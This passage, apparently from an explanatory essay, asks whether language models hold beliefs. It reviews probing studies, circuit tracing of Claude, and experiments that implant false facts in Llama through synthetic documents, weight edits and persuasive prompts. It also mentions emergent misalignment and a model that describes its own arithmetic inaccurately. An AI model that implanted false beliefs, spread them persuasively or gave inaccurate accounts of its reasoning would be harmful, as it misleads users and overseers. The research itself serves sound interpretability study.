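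One question about coherence is whether a model detects that some statements cannot be true. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B using 17 contradictions, paradoxes and philosophical puzzles, each with three variations and a similar statement that makes sense. One contradiction describes something that is red all over and not red, at the same time and in the same sense. Its sensible counterpart describes an object with one red side and one side of another colour.

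The model had to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and it got 55.3 per cent right. It often detected a flaw but chose the wrong label for it. It called 58 of the statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements.

A probe distinguished the sensible statements from the rest more evenly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 0.79 at layer 18. Programs that used only the length or wording of the statements scored between 0.49 and 0.54. Lee put all five versions of each case in either the training set or the test set, so the probe was never tested on a reworded version of a case it had trained on.

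The study did not compare impossible statements with ordinary false ones, such as "Paris is in Germany", so the probe may respond to neither falsehood nor impossibility as such. Lee says that the results do not establish a single concept of impossibility. Before calling the pattern a concept, Lee would want to see it work with new systems of rules and in other models, and help cause the model's judgements. The last condition is Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, which Lee did not test. Also, because every sensible statement was written as a partner for a strange one, the probe might have picked up some other difference between the two groups.

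### Must a belief aim at truth?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a pattern could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. It holds that being false is enough to make a belief defective. There is nothing wrong with imagining that I am head chef at a French restaurant, but if I falsely believe it, something has gone wrong, even if the belief makes me more confident in the kitchen.

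They apply this to a model trained only to predict text. Such a model may contain an accurate representation of the world, because that helps with prediction. But if a simpler and less accurate representation predicted the text better, that representation would fully serve its purpose. The model's internal states are good or bad according to how well they predict text, so none of them is a belief.

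Further training can change this. When people reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes part of the purpose of its internal states, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states can then become beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on texts selected because they were true. The researchers acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

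Suppose engineers trained two models on the same texts, chosen for their truth in the first case and for their style in the second, and the models ended up with exactly the same weights. Oddly, by this argument the first may have beliefs and the second does not, although no question, probe or experiment could reveal a difference. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that natural selection favoured humans who had more descendants, and that people came to track the truth as a by-product. If the purpose of a state depends only on the process that produced it, human beliefs might not aim at truth either. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that learning and perception give human brain states a further purpose, much as later training does for a model.

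The same paper also proposes a measure of how strongly a model believes something, for models that have beliefs. Ask whether p, and let A be the total probability the model gives to all ways of agreeing and D the total for all ways of disagreeing. Its degree of belief is then

A / (A + D).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.2 to evasive replies, its degree of belief in p is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This comes close to a single-test criterion, but Hofweber and colleagues say that it will not work for a model that has learned to lie, which is the usual weakness of such criteria.

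### Two routes to one answer

Probes can detect information in a model but don't show how the model arrived at it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activations into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas, and worked out which features influence which others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the work for general readers.

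*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The model seems to work out the answer and, at the same time, to associate the two cities.

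The model also adds in two ways at once. Given 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Its training text included many explanations of that method but no descriptions of its own activations.

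Other researchers have also studied how models add. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes work in which three models represented numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. One of them, GPT-J, got 80.5 per cent of two-digit sums right. The AI company Goodfire found a model that adds by solving several smaller problems in parallel. To add 6 and 8, it calculates the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and remainders on division by larger numbers can narrow the choice to 14.

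Each of the library's five programs had one route to "closed", so a technician could at least identify it. Claude uses two routes to reach "Austin" in a single calculation, and neither involves looking up a sentence stating where the capital is. A researcher who blocked one route and got the same answer could wrongly conclude that the model had not been using that route, just as a spare copy of a record can mislead a technician.

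The Anthropic researchers found that many of the same features are active when Claude reads equivalent phrases in English, French and Chinese. This is some evidence that a model can represent the content they share.

### Edits that do not spread

If a model believes something, changing the belief should change whatever depends on it. Ren and colleagues cite a finding by Kevin Meng and colleagues that once a model has encoded a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris, it uses that fact consistently across prompts. This suggests that a belief could be changed directly by finding the weights responsible for one fact and altering them.

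Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with AlphaEdit, one of the best methods of its kind. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe, for instance, that people should bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. The edits often implanted one aspect or consequence of the new claim, but the rest of the model's knowledge did not change to match. The edited weights were not as central to the model as the one sentence is to the library's stored-record program.

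The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes single statements. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant several paragraphs of supporting detail with each fact, so they had to split the paragraphs into sentences and edit them one at a time.

They had more success with synthetic documents. They had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the false fact for granted, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the result. They also tried the simplest method, asserting the fact in a very persuasive system prompt. They tested 24 false facts, from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

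### Testing how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues judged each implanted fact by its generality, robustness and internal representation. For generality, they gave the model tasks in which the fact mattered but never came up directly. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining ovens. The synthetic documents and the persuasive prompt usually passed, except on the most absurd facts, while the edits to weights failed.

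Robustness tests separated the two successful methods, prompting and training on synthetic documents. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. The model often gave up the claim when it had only been prompted, but after training on synthetic documents it usually held on to the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Extra thinking made almost no difference either. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, considered the usual advice to bake at 350 degrees and still decided on 450.

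To examine the internal representation, they trained a probe on 200 ordinary questions and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false, whether the false fact had been implanted by the prompt or by the documents. A tester who used only this probe would have concluded that the prompted model believed the false fact, even though the model abandoned it under pressure.

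They then set a harder test with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones and trained probes to find the false ones. The probes found none of the false facts about events after the model's original training. Of the five about earlier events that were merely conceivable, the probes missed three. They caught most of the rest. But the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal text, and the probes may have detected traces of this. Even if a probe can tell the false facts from the true ones, that doesn't mean the model disbelieves the false ones.

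The claim about gravity produced the clearest conflict. The trained model used the false inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could also find the error in a text that stated the law when the researchers asked it to. One task suggests that it believes the law and the other that it does not. It is more accurate to say which tasks the false law affects than to say that the model "believes" or "doesn't believe" it.

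### Believing like Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used similar tests on models playing historical figures. A model playing Charles Darwin may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that many scientists of Darwin's time believed in. The researchers measured whether such statements moved towards "true" on a probe's scale, where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also made the model assert such a claim, replied that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often the model stood by it. Finally, they asked the model questions whose answers depended on the claim.

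They compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. The lightest used 300 in-character answers for each figure. A more thorough kind, which we call character training, also taught the model to describe itself as that person. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They used different false claims for the misaligned model, and its probe result in the table is for denials and endorsements of historical atrocities.

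| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model that had learned only to answer like Darwin mostly dropped his opinions when challenged, and the probe detected little change, which supports the view that it was playing a part. The other two results are harder to interpret. Character training made the model defend its claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe's reading less than half as much. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what the probe and the behavioural tests show together, and they warn that the probe may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text.

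In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, a prompt to play a character hardly changed the probe's reading, while Slocum and colleagues' persuasive prompts usually reversed it. The methods differ in several ways, but one possible explanation is that the persuasive prompts gave the model reasons to accept the claim, while the character prompt only gave it a part to play. Gemini likewise kept insisting that it was Qwen after being told that it was, but not after being told to pretend.

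### Agents that keep notes

Some systems built on language models contain sentences that a technician can look up. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues created a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents were language agents, programs that use a language model to observe, remember and plan. Each agent recorded its observations in a text file. The file soon became too long to use in full, so the language model rated each memory's importance and picked out the relevant ones. It then drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the other residents and asking what they would like to do there.

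In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories. The agent acts in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, and the best way to make sense of its many conversations is to suppose that it wants to hold a party. On Fodor's theory, its language of thought is English. It also has beliefs and desires on Lewis's functionalism, because the designers built the files to work as everyday psychology says beliefs and desires do. The exceptions are theories that require conscious experience or an internal organisation like the human brain's.

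One proposal is that an agent believes P when its file contains a sentence that says P, and desires P when the file contains "You desire that P". This is too simple as a rule for reading the files. "You desire that the party goes well" is itself a sentence in the file, so the rule implies that the agent believes it has this desire. That may be harmless, but the rule also counts plans as beliefs. If an agent writes "I will meet Maria at noon" and then changes its mind, the old plan may stay in the file with nothing to mark it as abandoned, and the rule would still count it as a belief.

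We can test the rule by having such an agent handle the library's bookings. Suppose its file says "The branch is closed on Mondays", and it refuses a Monday booking. A technician changes "closed" to "open" and tries again. If the agent now accepts the booking, tells visitors that the branch is open and plans a Monday reading group, the sentence functioned as a belief. If it still refuses, it may not have retrieved the sentence, or it may be relying on another note or on something it learned in training. A note the agent never retrieves is like the old newsletter that no part of the library's program opened.

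The agent also believes things that are nowhere in its file. If a visitor cannot come on Monday, it will offer an appointment the next day, Tuesday, although the file doesn't say that Tuesday follows Monday. The technician can add the sentence "Tuesday comes before Monday" to the file and see whether the agent's appointments change. If the agent ignores the sentence or reports it as a mistake, it doesn't believe the sentence, even though the sentence is in its memory.
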